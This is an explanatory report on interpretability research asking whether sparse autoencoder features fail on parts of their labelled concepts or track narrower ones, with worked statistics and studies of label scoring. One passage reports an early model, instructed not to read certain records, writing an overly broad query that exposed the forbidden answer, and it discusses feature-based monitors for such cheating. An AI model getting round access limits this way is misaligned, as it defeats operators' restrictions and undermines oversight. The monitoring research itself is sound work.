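# Whether a Neural Network Feature Misses Part of a Concept or Tracks a Narrower One

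## What a missed example can mean

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the numbers it computes internally. One common method breaks this activity into many thousands of components called features. Each feature is active on only some inputs, and researchers name it after those inputs, so a feature that responds to passages about equations and proofs becomes the "mathematics" feature. The name often covers inputs that don't activate the feature. For example, the "mathematics" feature may stay inactive on a clearly mathematical passage. It may be a poor detector of mathematics or a good detector of something narrower, such as algebra. Researchers cannot tell which from the examples they used to name the feature, because the feature was active on all of them.

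### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations carry rich information about the computation but are opaque to a human reader as raw lists. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, and much of the field works on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. A concept's underlying direction is the one the network itself uses.

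Single neurons, the network's built-in units, would be the easiest things to name, but early work found many that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than dimensions represents them along directions that are almost at right angles, so a single neuron helps represent several concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found the neurons significantly less interpretable than the features.

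That verdict on neurons is now disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for an early and much-studied image network. Its late layers had architectural problems, and after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons of language models to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Returning to neurons would not remove the problem of missed examples, however. Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons partly from top-activating passages and automated descriptions, the same kind of evidence used to name features.

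Most of the work on missed examples concerns features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features at a time. It has two parts. The encoder decides when a feature fires. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the activation of feature *i* on an activation vector **x** is

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

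Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a learned direction, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The feature therefore fires only when **x** extends far enough along the encoder direction to overcome the offset. The decoder then adds up what the active features contribute:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Each feature has its own decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the vector $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant, and the sum $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ should come out close to the original **x**. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the loss, which is the average over many activation vectors of

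$$|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(a_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + a_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + a_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with total feature activity, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoder to compensate. The SAE's width is its number of features, *F*, and its L0 is the average number of features active on one input. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

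No term in this loss refers to a human category. The loss doesn't penalize a feature for firing on only a third of neuroscience passages if other features can reconstruct the activations on the rest without increasing the loss. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, stress that SAE features are learned approximations of a model, whereas neurons are part of the model itself. A network may therefore have a direction for neuroscience that is present in a passage even though the nearest SAE feature doesn't fire.

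### How a feature gets its label

An SAE produces numbered features without names. Since nobody can read millions of them, a language model usually writes a short description of each, called its label. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They sort documents by how strongly the feature fires on them and sample ten from across the range, including some on which it is inactive. They cut each document to a snippet around the token with the highest activation, highlight every token on which the feature exceeds a tenth of its maximum, and ask a language model for a description of at most 20 words. To check the label, they show it to the model with 50 documents and ask how strongly the feature fired on each. The label's score is the correlation between these guesses and the true activations. *Scaling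 Monosemanticity* (2026), a later version of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, calls such a label "a kind of helpful 'variable name'".

Labels made this way tend to be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on the word "Tom", but only after "Hello". If the documents never contain "Tom" without "Hello" before it, the language model will probably label the feature "Tom", and the check will give that label a perfect score because no document could expose the error. They also asked language models to turn a subset of their labels into search patterns, then compared the matches with where the features actually fired. About half the labels were essentially perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already warned of an "illusion" of interpretability when explanations are overly broad.

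*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test of labels, in which a language model wrote ten sentences from each label and the researchers counted how many drove the feature above half its recorded maximum. For the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts SAE features, between 16% and 38% of sentences passed, depending on the model and layer. Sentences that activated a feature weakly counted as failures, so these percentages understate how often the features fired. One label described web development and programming instructions, but a sample text about HTML produced no activation, while a text about the programming language Dart drove the feature well past its recorded maximum. For another feature, an early stage of the paper's own labelling system wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the sentences passed. The final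 label specified shipbuilding and commissioning, with an emphasis on the Royal Navy, and all of its sentences passed. The two cases show that how reliable a feature looks can depend on how it is described.

A good score for one label is also less reliable evidence than it seems. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored a few hundred features, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. Average scores were mostly stable. But when they drew a new random set of activating examples, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less, under three of the four scoring methods.

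Even with stable scores, activating examples cannot include a miss, which is an input that falls under the label but does not activate the feature, because they are sampled only from inputs on which the feature fires. Tian and colleagues note that such examples reveal what a feature does but leave open what it fails to do. Adding random inactive documents helps little. For example, most random documents have nothing to do with neuroscience, so they cannot show which neuroscience passages a "neuroscience" feature misses.

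### Sensitivity and specificity

Two conditional probabilities make the gap precise. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) define them as follows:

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{concept present})$$

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{feature fires})$$

Sensitivity is also called recall. Specificity here means what statisticians call precision, whereas in statistics "specificity" means the probability that a detector does not fire when the concept is absent. Papers that grade the label instead of the feature reverse recall and precision, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the feature fires. A label with "good recall but poor precision" therefore belongs to a feature with high specificity and low sensitivity.

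What a missed example means depends heavily on the feature's label. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 passages about neuroscience, 300 of which discuss books and courses, along with many passages on other subjects.

| Passages (invented data) | Number | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience books and courses | 300 | 270 |
| Other neuroscience | 700 | 20 |
| Outside neuroscience | many | 10 |

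The feature fires 300 times in all, and its scores depend on which label we give it. Under the label "neuroscience", its sensitivity is 290/1,000, or 29%, and its specificity is 290/300, or 97%. Under the label "neuroscience books and courses", its sensitivity and specificity are both 270/300, or 90%.

The results also depend on which passages are tested. If the collection held 700 passages on books and courses and 300 on the rest of neuroscience, and the feature fired at the same rates within each group, its sensitivity to "neuroscience" would rise from 29% to about 64%, while its sensitivity to "neuroscience books and courses" would stay at 90%. A sensitivity figure therefore means little unless the test passages represent how the concept normally appears. Specificity depends on the amount of unrelated text. With ten times as many passages from outside neuroscience and the same firing rate,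 the feature would produce 100 false alarms, and its specificity would fall from 97% to 74%.

Templeton and colleagues presented a "brain sciences" feature that fires on discussions of neuroscience books and courses, and also on cognitive science, psychology and related philosophy. Anthropic researchers later found a passage about the molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. A language model rated the passage's relevance to neuroscience at 10 out of 10, but the feature did not fire on any of its tokens. The researchers also found a different feature that fires close to the word "brain", often where the original feature is silent. Several features may together cover a concept, so the low sensitivity of one feature does not show that the SAE as a whole has lost it.

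### Three readings of a miss

A missed example can mean that the label is correct but the feature detects the broad concept poorly. If this were true of the invented feature, its misses would share no theme. It would fire on one passage about nerve growth and ignore another that differed only in wording.

A missed example can also mean that the feature is a good detector of a subconcept, a concept whose instances all belong to the broader one, as algebra belongs to mathematics. In that case, the label is too broad. The missed examples share a subject, and a narrower label predicts them. Wide SAEs are likely to contain such features, since several narrow features often replace one broad feature from a smaller SAE (an effect known as splitting).

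The firing pattern may also match no natural category. This can happen through absorption, when a general feature stops firing on some cases because a more specific feature also represents the general concept there. The general feature then fires across a broad concept except in those cases, so neither the broad label nor a simple narrower one fits.

Raw counts cannot decide between these readings, because it is always possible to define a category that fits a given set of firings. The label "passages on which this feature fires" has perfect sensitivity and specificity but explains nothing. A narrower label is credible only if someone can apply it without consulting the feature and it predicts the feature's behaviour on new passages. There is some evidence that the search for a better fit can go too far. When He and colleagues let their system choose among more candidate labels according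 to the activation each produced, the chosen labels triggered the features more reliably but described their effects on the model's output less well. The researchers suspect that the selection had made the labels too narrow.

### Why the difference matters

Tian and colleagues use a feature labelled "harmful requests" to show why missed examples matter. If it fires on all harmful requests, a researcher who works out its role has learned how the model handles harmful requests in general. If it fires on only some of them, the researcher has learned only about those, and a safety filter built on the feature lets the others through. A feature that detects harmful requests poorly calls for a better SAE, whereas one that reliably detects a narrower category, such as requests about weapons, needs a new label and other features to cover the remaining kinds of harm.

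In work published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use SAE features to detect harmful intent in user prompts. No single feature could fit even the training examples. Groups of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a concept from the activations, was nearly perfect on both. The team did not determine why the SAE features did worse. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE worked as intended and the probe combined many narrower concepts. Or the model may represent the concept, and the SAE learned it badly. The probe's success is compatible with either explanation, because it shows only that the information is present in the activations.

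The question has since become more practical. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety work, including monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. In an example from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search query so broad that the forbidden answer appeared in the results. The reviewers judged this an accident because "no concerning features were active" when the model wrote the query. Features associated with cheating did fire once the answer appeared, which is some evidence that they work in this setting. But we can't tell from the label "cheating" how reliably they would also fire when a model makes a query too broad on purpose.

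## Testing a feature against its label

The most direct way to look for misses is to collect inputs to which the label applies and count how often the feature fires on them. Researchers have to identify these inputs without relying on the feature, and mistakes can make a good feature look bad. They have used formulas, language models, hand-written variants and translations to do this.

### Concepts that a program can recognise

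Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small language model with a single layer and an SAE of 4,096 features. They picked features for contexts that a program can recognise from characters alone: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences, and base64, a format that encodes data as letters, digits and two symbols. For each context they built a proxy, a formula that estimates how much more likely a string *s* is in that context than in the training text as a whole:

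$$\text{score}(s) = \log\frac{P(s\mid\text{context})}{P(s)}$$

A positive score means the string is more typical of the context than of text in general. The DNA proxy, for instance, modeled a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the main Arabic feature fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. However, the feature did not fire on all Arabic script. In a random sample, it did not fire on five instances of "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When the model's tokenizer split an Arabic character into several tokens, the main feature typically fired only on the last. The pattern in these misses suggests that the feature covers Arabic script except for certain tokens that other features handle.

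The Arabic feature and its proxy had a correlation of 0.74 over 40 million tokens, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both misses and false alarms lower a correlation, so this figure is not the feature's sensitivity. The DNA feature had a correlation of 0.8 with its proxy, and most of the disagreements the researchers displayed were errors by the proxy. For example, the proxy rejected real DNA sequences that contained a space, while the feature fired on them. The correlation for the base64 feature was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to an overly broad proxy, which also accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE had a separate feature. A low correlation could therefore result from how the concept was defined, even if a program could apply the definition exactly, and the researchers had to read individual cases to find out.

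Most concepts have no characteristic set of characters. Bricken and colleagues mention text about fantasy games as a case where a simple proxy would be hard to write. Keywords are a poor substitute, since the passage about nerve fibres and scar tissue that the "brain sciences" feature missed contains neither "brain" nor "neuroscience", and a search for those words would have missed it too. Tian and colleagues describe a partly automatic alternative from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. This method fits short word patterns with wildcards to a feature's activating examples and then searches for other matching text, but such patterns still capture wording more easily than subject matter.

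### Using a language model to find the concept

In July 2024, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic replaced the formula with a language model. They gave Claude a snippet of text and a concept, and asked it to consider how often the snippet mentions the concept and how central the concept is to the snippet's meaning, then rate the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The researchers preferred this to having Claude write test passages, because recognising a concept in existing text is easier than writing passages that cover all the ways it can arise, in realistic proportions.

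The team set out to test the four features that *Scaling Monosemanticity* used as its main examples of interpretable features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and popular tourist attractions. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens. The bridge came up too rarely to test. For the other three, the team took the snippets rated 9 or higher and ran Claude 3 Sonnet on each one within a 2,048-token context. They counted a feature as detecting the concept if it fired on any token of the snippet.

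By this lenient standard, the three features still failed to fire in most of the snippets.

| Highlighted feature | A passage on which it did not fire | What the most sensitive feature responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Brain sciences | Molecules that stop axons (nerve fibres) from growing through a scar (rated 10) | Experimental methods in studies of human subjects |
| Transit infrastructure | Traffic on a city's ring road, and whether to bore or blast a tunnel (rated 9) | The researchers could not tell |
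| Popular tourist attractions | A documentary's narration about the temple of Angkor Wat in Cambodia (rated 9) | The history of tourist attractions |

When the team ranked every feature in the SAE by how many of these snippets it fired in, the highlighted ones ranked in the top 0.1 to 10%. In an SAE with a million features, a feature in the top 0.1% could still rank behind about a thousand others. A higher rank doesn't necessarily mean a better feature, because a feature that fired on every comma would also rank near the top. Two of the three most sensitive features were poor matches for the concept. The feature for human-subject experiments also fires on studies unrelated to the brain, and the top transit feature had no clear meaning. The best of the three, for the history of tourist attractions, fired in every snippet rated 9 or higher but missed some when the team lowered the threshold.

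The missed passages differ noticeably from the examples used to name the features. Several of the published examples for the brain sciences feature come from people recommending books or asking what to study, whereas the axon passage reads like a research article. The tourist feature's examples include someone's trip to the Louvre, but the Angkor Wat narration recounts a king's vision and an invasion in 1177. The transit examples all involve a bridge, tunnel or aqueduct that people have to cross, often as a bottleneck, while the missed passage is about planning routes and digging tunnels. These contrasts suggest that each feature tracks something narrower than its label. But there is only one missed passage per feature, and Turner and colleagues did not write narrower labels and test them. They did find that different features tended to fire on different types of snippet within the same concept.

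The ratings are also open to doubt. Claude gave the Angkor Wat passage a 9 for "Monuments and popular tourist destinations" while acknowledging that the text does not explicitly discuss tourism. A stricter rater might not have counted the passage as a miss. Turner and colleagues found that different versions of Claude usually agreed with each other and with human spot checks, but models may share an interpretation of a vague concept that people do not. In *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. They accept a definition as clear only if two annotators who apply it independently reach a kappa of at least 0.70. On one set of definitions for science and technology news, kappa was about 0.36 higher between two language models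 than between two people.

Turner and colleagues also tried to explain the missed snippets with other interpretable features, but only partly succeeded. Some of the gap might therefore exist because the SAE did not capture everything that Claude 3 Sonnet represents.

### Changing one thing at a time

Filtering a dataset gives an estimate of how often a feature misses its concept. To find out what the feature responds to instead, a researcher can write inputs that differ in one respect and see which differences change its activation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* did this with a feature that fired on a bug in a short Python function, the misspelled variable name "rihgt". That observation alone fits several labels, including typos in Python, typos in any text, and programming errors.

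The feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on typos in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector. It did fire on code that divided by zero or passed invalid input to a function, so it was not limited to typos. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspected that other features cover further kinds of error.

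If the researchers had settled on the label "typos" at the start, they would have counted every typo in English prose as a miss. The label "errors in code" removes those misses. It is narrower than "typos" because it excludes prose, but also broader because it includes division by zero. A missed example may therefore mean that the label should be a different category, not just a smaller part of the original one. This method tests only the differences that someone thought to try, and a few hand-written cases cannot show how often the feature fires on coding errors in general.

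The same researchers checked whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature depended on English. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and removed any English in parentheses. The feature fired strongly on every version and had the highest average activation of any feature each time. This was an easy test, because the first sentence of an encyclopedia article is a very clear example of text about its subject. It also covered only one feature, and later work suggests that many others do worse.

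### The same sentence in two scripts

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran a similar test on about 2,300 features from four layers of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The study used Serbian because its speakers write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. The two versions of a sentence have the same words, grammar and meaning, so a feature that tracks only meaning should activate equally on both.

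Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations into English, Russian and Serbian, and converted the Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin script. Claude paraphrased each English sentence and translated the paraphrase into Russian and Serbian, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. Karne then recorded which SAE features were active at the final token of each text.

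To enter the test, a feature had to fire on both the English original of a sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature that fires on both probably responds to something in the meaning. A language model then read the features' labels, which came from Neuronpedia, and discarded any feature whose label described spelling, formatting or a particular language. This left between 1,072 and 2,236 pairs of a feature and a sentence at each layer. For a given layer and a given version of the sentences, such as Serbian in Cyrillic, the miss rate is

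$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the feature is silent on that version}}{\text{all pairs at that layer}}$$

A feature counts once for every sentence on which it qualified, so one that fires often carries more weight than one that fires rarely.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic/Latin ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
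| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the deepest tested, the features missed an average of 30.1% of the Serbian sentences, about four times the rate for reworded English. They missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. At layer 16, there was no clear difference between the alphabets. Paraphrasing the Serbian sentences changed the miss rates by only 1 to 3 percentage points, so the wording was not the cause. Two smaller Gemma models showed the same pattern, with Cyrillic-to-Latin ratios of 1.33 and 1.18 at their deepest tested layers.

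The fourfold gap may be overstated, because Karne selected features that fired on the English original, which favours a low miss rate on an English paraphrase. Karne therefore treats the sizes of the gaps between languages as upper limits. The Serbian miss rate at layer 53 was only about twice the rate for the Russian originals. The English–Serbian ratio grew from layer 16 to layer 53 more because English misses halved than because Serbian misses rose. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is safer, because Karne used neither version to select features.

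The labels play a smaller role in the study than its title suggests. No label appears in the formula, and when Karne skipped the step that discarded features by their labels, the Cyrillic/Latin ratios were statistically indistinguishable from those with the step included. The experiment mainly measures whether a feature behaves consistently across translations. An inconsistency is a miss only if the sentence contains the labelled concept. Karne checked 60 cases counted as misses by hand and found the concept at least partly present in 58% of them, and clearly present in 42%. In one example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Cyrillic one. The sentence is not obviously about emergency preparedness in any language. In the cases where the labelled concept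 was absent, the label had not captured what made the feature fire.

For the remaining misses, the features may be insensitive in Serbian, or they may track something tied to the languages that the model handles best. The difference between alphabets is the best evidence for insensitivity. Both versions have the same subject, so a narrower subject can't explain the difference. The miss rates also rise as the likely amount of training text falls. English accounts for roughly 40–45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, while Russian accounts for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. One estimate puts Serbian usage at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. Perhaps the model represents the same content less strongly in forms that were rare in its training text, and the feature's activation then falls below its firing threshold.

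But a miss rate of 30% could arise in two ways. Every feature might miss about three Serbian sentences in ten, or three features in ten might never fire on Serbian while the rest always do. The features that never fire on Serbian could still be very reliable detectors of something narrower, such as political leaders in English and Russian text. Looking at individual features does little to distinguish the two cases, because at layer 53 the pool contained only about 2.5 sentences per feature.

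The gap also grows with depth, which gives some support to the second reading. Earlier research suggests that later layers specialise in producing the next word in a particular language. A late feature that helps produce English or Russian words about politics would therefore probably not fire on a Serbian sentence about politics. Karne raised a related possibility but could not establish it.

Tokenization is a less likely but possible cause. Gemma splits Serbian into about 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the active features of the two versions overlapped. That check used all active features, averaged over all layers, so it does not directly test whether tokenization caused the misses at layer 53. Karne also notes that a more general feature may fire when the expected one does not, so the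 SAE might still represent some of the content.

### How label scores treat missed cases

Researchers have scored far more labels than they have tested features, and most scores measure how well a label predicts when a feature fires. In principle, such a score should fall when the label applies but the feature doesn't fire. Whether it does depends on how the researchers choose examples where the feature is inactive.

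In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed that a label with a high score can still describe a neuron poorly. They tested labels that Bills and colleagues had generated with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, sampling 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the best label scores. To find misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence. To find false alarms, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label applied.

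The neurons fired on 64% of the cases their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the cases the neurons fired on. In this report's terms, sensitivity was 0.64 and specificity was 0.50, which the paper calls precision and recall. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labelled with Linux and robots fired on "Raspberry Pi" but not on "Ubuntu". The original scores barely predicted these errors, with a correlation of −0.1 with a combined measure of the two error rates.

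Huang and colleagues explain this with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Only a passage containing "2001" can expose the error. If a fraction *p* of all passages contain it, the probability that at least one of the five random passages does is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

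If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test will reveal the error about 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the label can get a perfect score even though the neuron misses half of what the label describes.

Later methods use more examples but often don't fix this problem. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced a score called detection that takes less compute. A language model reads the label and a set of passages, and judges which passages activate the feature. In a related score, fuzzing, the model judges whether the correct tokens have been marked. To compare ways of writing labels, the researchers scored each feature on 100 activating passages, drawn evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 on which it was inactive. If a concept appears in one passage in a thousand, 100 random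 inactive passages have a less than 10% chance of including it. Even if they do, one wrong answer out of 200 would barely change the score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive examples needs more work.

They also found that a label's errors depend on the examples used to write it. Labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific, but failed to predict many weaker activations. Labels based on the full range of activations covered more of the weaker ones, but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A feature appears to fire outside its concept when its label is too narrow, and to miss part of the concept when the label is too broad.

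*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder inactive examples to the test. For each feature, it uses up to 50 activating passages, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 more on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. Features with similar directions often have related meanings, so these added passages are much more likely than the random ones to contain the labelled concept. For example, if a feature for neuroscience books is labelled "neuroscience", a passage that activates a neighbouring feature for brain anatomy could show that the label is too broad. However, the harder examples will not include a missed passage if no similar feature fires on it.

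*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends treating a label as a hypothesis and testing it on new positive examples and difficult negative ones. It adds that the right test depends on the claim. A feature for a grammatical contrast should still work when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not. By that standard, failing to activate on a translation is a failure for a feature labelled "political leaders" but not for one labelled with an English phrase.

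The kind of dataset labelling that Turner and colleagues used has also spread. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a language model to mark which feature labels from a list applied to each text. Because of the cost, only 1,000 of the 5,000 texts were labelled this way. The model was told to count a label as present if the text had the property or was merely "related to the feature's concept". This loose rule broadens every concept, so features appear to miss more examples.

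The choice of text also affects scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the label and the label's phrasing together affected scores more than the type of SAE did. The text collection alone accounted for 50% of the variance in detection scores on one of their two models, and the type of SAE for at most 11%. They note that a feature whose score changes between Wikipedia and computer code may be specific to one domain, which would be a real property of the feature. But rankings also changed between two general collections of web text, where that explanation is much less plausible.

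### A fault in the label or in the feature

Because all of these tests compare a label with a feature, a mismatch does not show which of the two is at fault. Some labels are too vague to determine whether there is a mismatch at all. Huang and colleagues cite the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the feature does not activate on a question mark, that is a miss under the first half of the label but not under the second. More than 30% of the labels in their dataset contained the phrase "related to", which causes the same problem. For example, a label about pizza and related food could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza.

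Labels are often wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe features and then examined cases where their descriptions appeared to disagree with the existing labels. It attributed 43.5% of these apparent disagreements to poor original labels and 27% to clear mistakes by the trained models. One feature fired on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its label described technical and computational terms. Testing the feature against that label would have shown that it does not fire on most technical text, but not how well it detects contrasts. The researchers could identify this fault because the label did not fit even the examples that activated the feature, whereas a label that is only too broad would fit them.

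In August 2024, researchers at Anthropic built an evaluation from pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only one involved a chosen concept. They looked for features that fired on only one sentence in a pair, then gave Claude examples of what activates each feature and asked it to predict which sentence activated it. They had often seen features behave in ways their apparent meanings could not explain. For example, a "flower" feature fired on a description of one kind of flower but not another. They wrote that in such cases, either the features do not precisely capture interpretable concepts or the interpretations are not precise enough. The evaluation measures how common the problem is but does not distinguish between the two causes.

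Rewriting the label can help, as it did with the code error feature, but if the feature still misses cases under the new label, the same question remains. Tian and colleagues observe that earlier measurements of sensitivity all depended on an intermediate description of the feature, whether a written label, a word pattern or a list of concepts. An error in that description appears in the result as a property of the feature.

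## Testing a feature without a label

Tian and colleagues deal with this problem by leaving out the description. They show a language model passages that activate a feature, ask it to write similar ones, and count how many of these also activate the feature. The score estimates how reliably the feature fires on text like the original passages.

### From examples to new passages

The researchers start with 2 million tokens of ordinary text. For each feature, they find tokens on which it fires and cut out a snippet from ten tokens before to ten tokens after. They collect 15 snippets, ten with the highest activations and five chosen at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked.

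GPT-4.1-mini then receives the snippets with the activating tokens marked. Its instructions are to keep whatever all the examples have in common, to vary the new texts in the same ways and to the same degree, and to add no new kind of variation. The shared trait might be a topic, a grammatical structure, a name or even a punctuation mark. A single query produces ten new texts, and the researchers run each one through the original model and the SAE:

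$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{generated texts on which the feature fires}}{10}$$

A label can spoil such a test. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) examines a feature whose automatic label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but which activated mainly on informal French. A researcher working from the label would probably write English sentences about troubleshooting, see no activation, and conclude that the feature was insensitive. A language model shown 15 snippets of informal French instead of the label will write more informal French.

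In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues found that adding automatic labels to the prompt made the generated texts activate the features less often, which they think happened because the labels were sometimes too general. They argue that without a label, the score measures sensitivity as if the feature had a perfect explanation, one precise enough to produce texts that people can't tell from real examples. A low score would then mean that the feature is unreliable, because there is no label that could be wrong or too broad.

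Unlike the tests in the previous section, this method can give a narrow feature a high score. Given examples of the "brain sciences" feature, a generator would write more passages about what to read or study, and the feature might score well even though it misses most text about neuroscience. A high score is therefore evidence that a feature reliably detects something, which may be much narrower than its label. Because the test includes no texts on which the feature should stay inactive, a high score doesn't show that the feature responds only to that thing.

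### Which features the test leaves out

To enter the test, a feature had to provide 15 snippets from the 2 million tokens, which excluded features that fire less than about once in 130,000 tokens. It also had to fire on at least 90% of its own snippets after the researchers cut them out of the surrounding text. Many features failed this second condition, presumably because they depend on something earlier in the document. They would have failed on short generated texts for the same reason, so including them would have made a need for context look like poor sensitivity.

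The filtering removed 35% of features on average from SAEBench, a public collection of SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each. In Gemma Scope, a set of larger SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, it removed 51% of features from SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with one million. The results for the million-feature SAEs therefore describe only about one feature in five, the ones that a few nearby words are enough to activate.

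### Scores and width

To examine individual features, Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 from a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, and 2,061 passed the filters. Most scored well. Of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. They describe this as "many interpretable features" with poor sensitivity, but the proportions are about 6% and 2%.

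With only ten texts per feature, chance could account for some of these scores. If the texts were independent, a feature that fires on 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may be only moderately unreliable. It would score 0.2 or less about once in 600 tests, too rarely to explain the 23.

A few of the lowest scores may be due to the generated texts. Eight features with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the feature. A real snippet usually has ten tokens before those words. About 30% of all generated texts had five or fewer. These texts were less likely to activate the feature, though most still did.

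The interpretability score is only a rough guide, since van der Ben and colleagues showed how much such scores depend on the scoring pipeline. Tian and colleagues found that features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores mostly looked interpretable when they read the examples. The correlation between sensitivity and interpretability scores was only 0.24. Sensitivity was almost unrelated to how often a feature fires (correlation −0.06), so high sensitivity scores do not come just from features that fire on everything.

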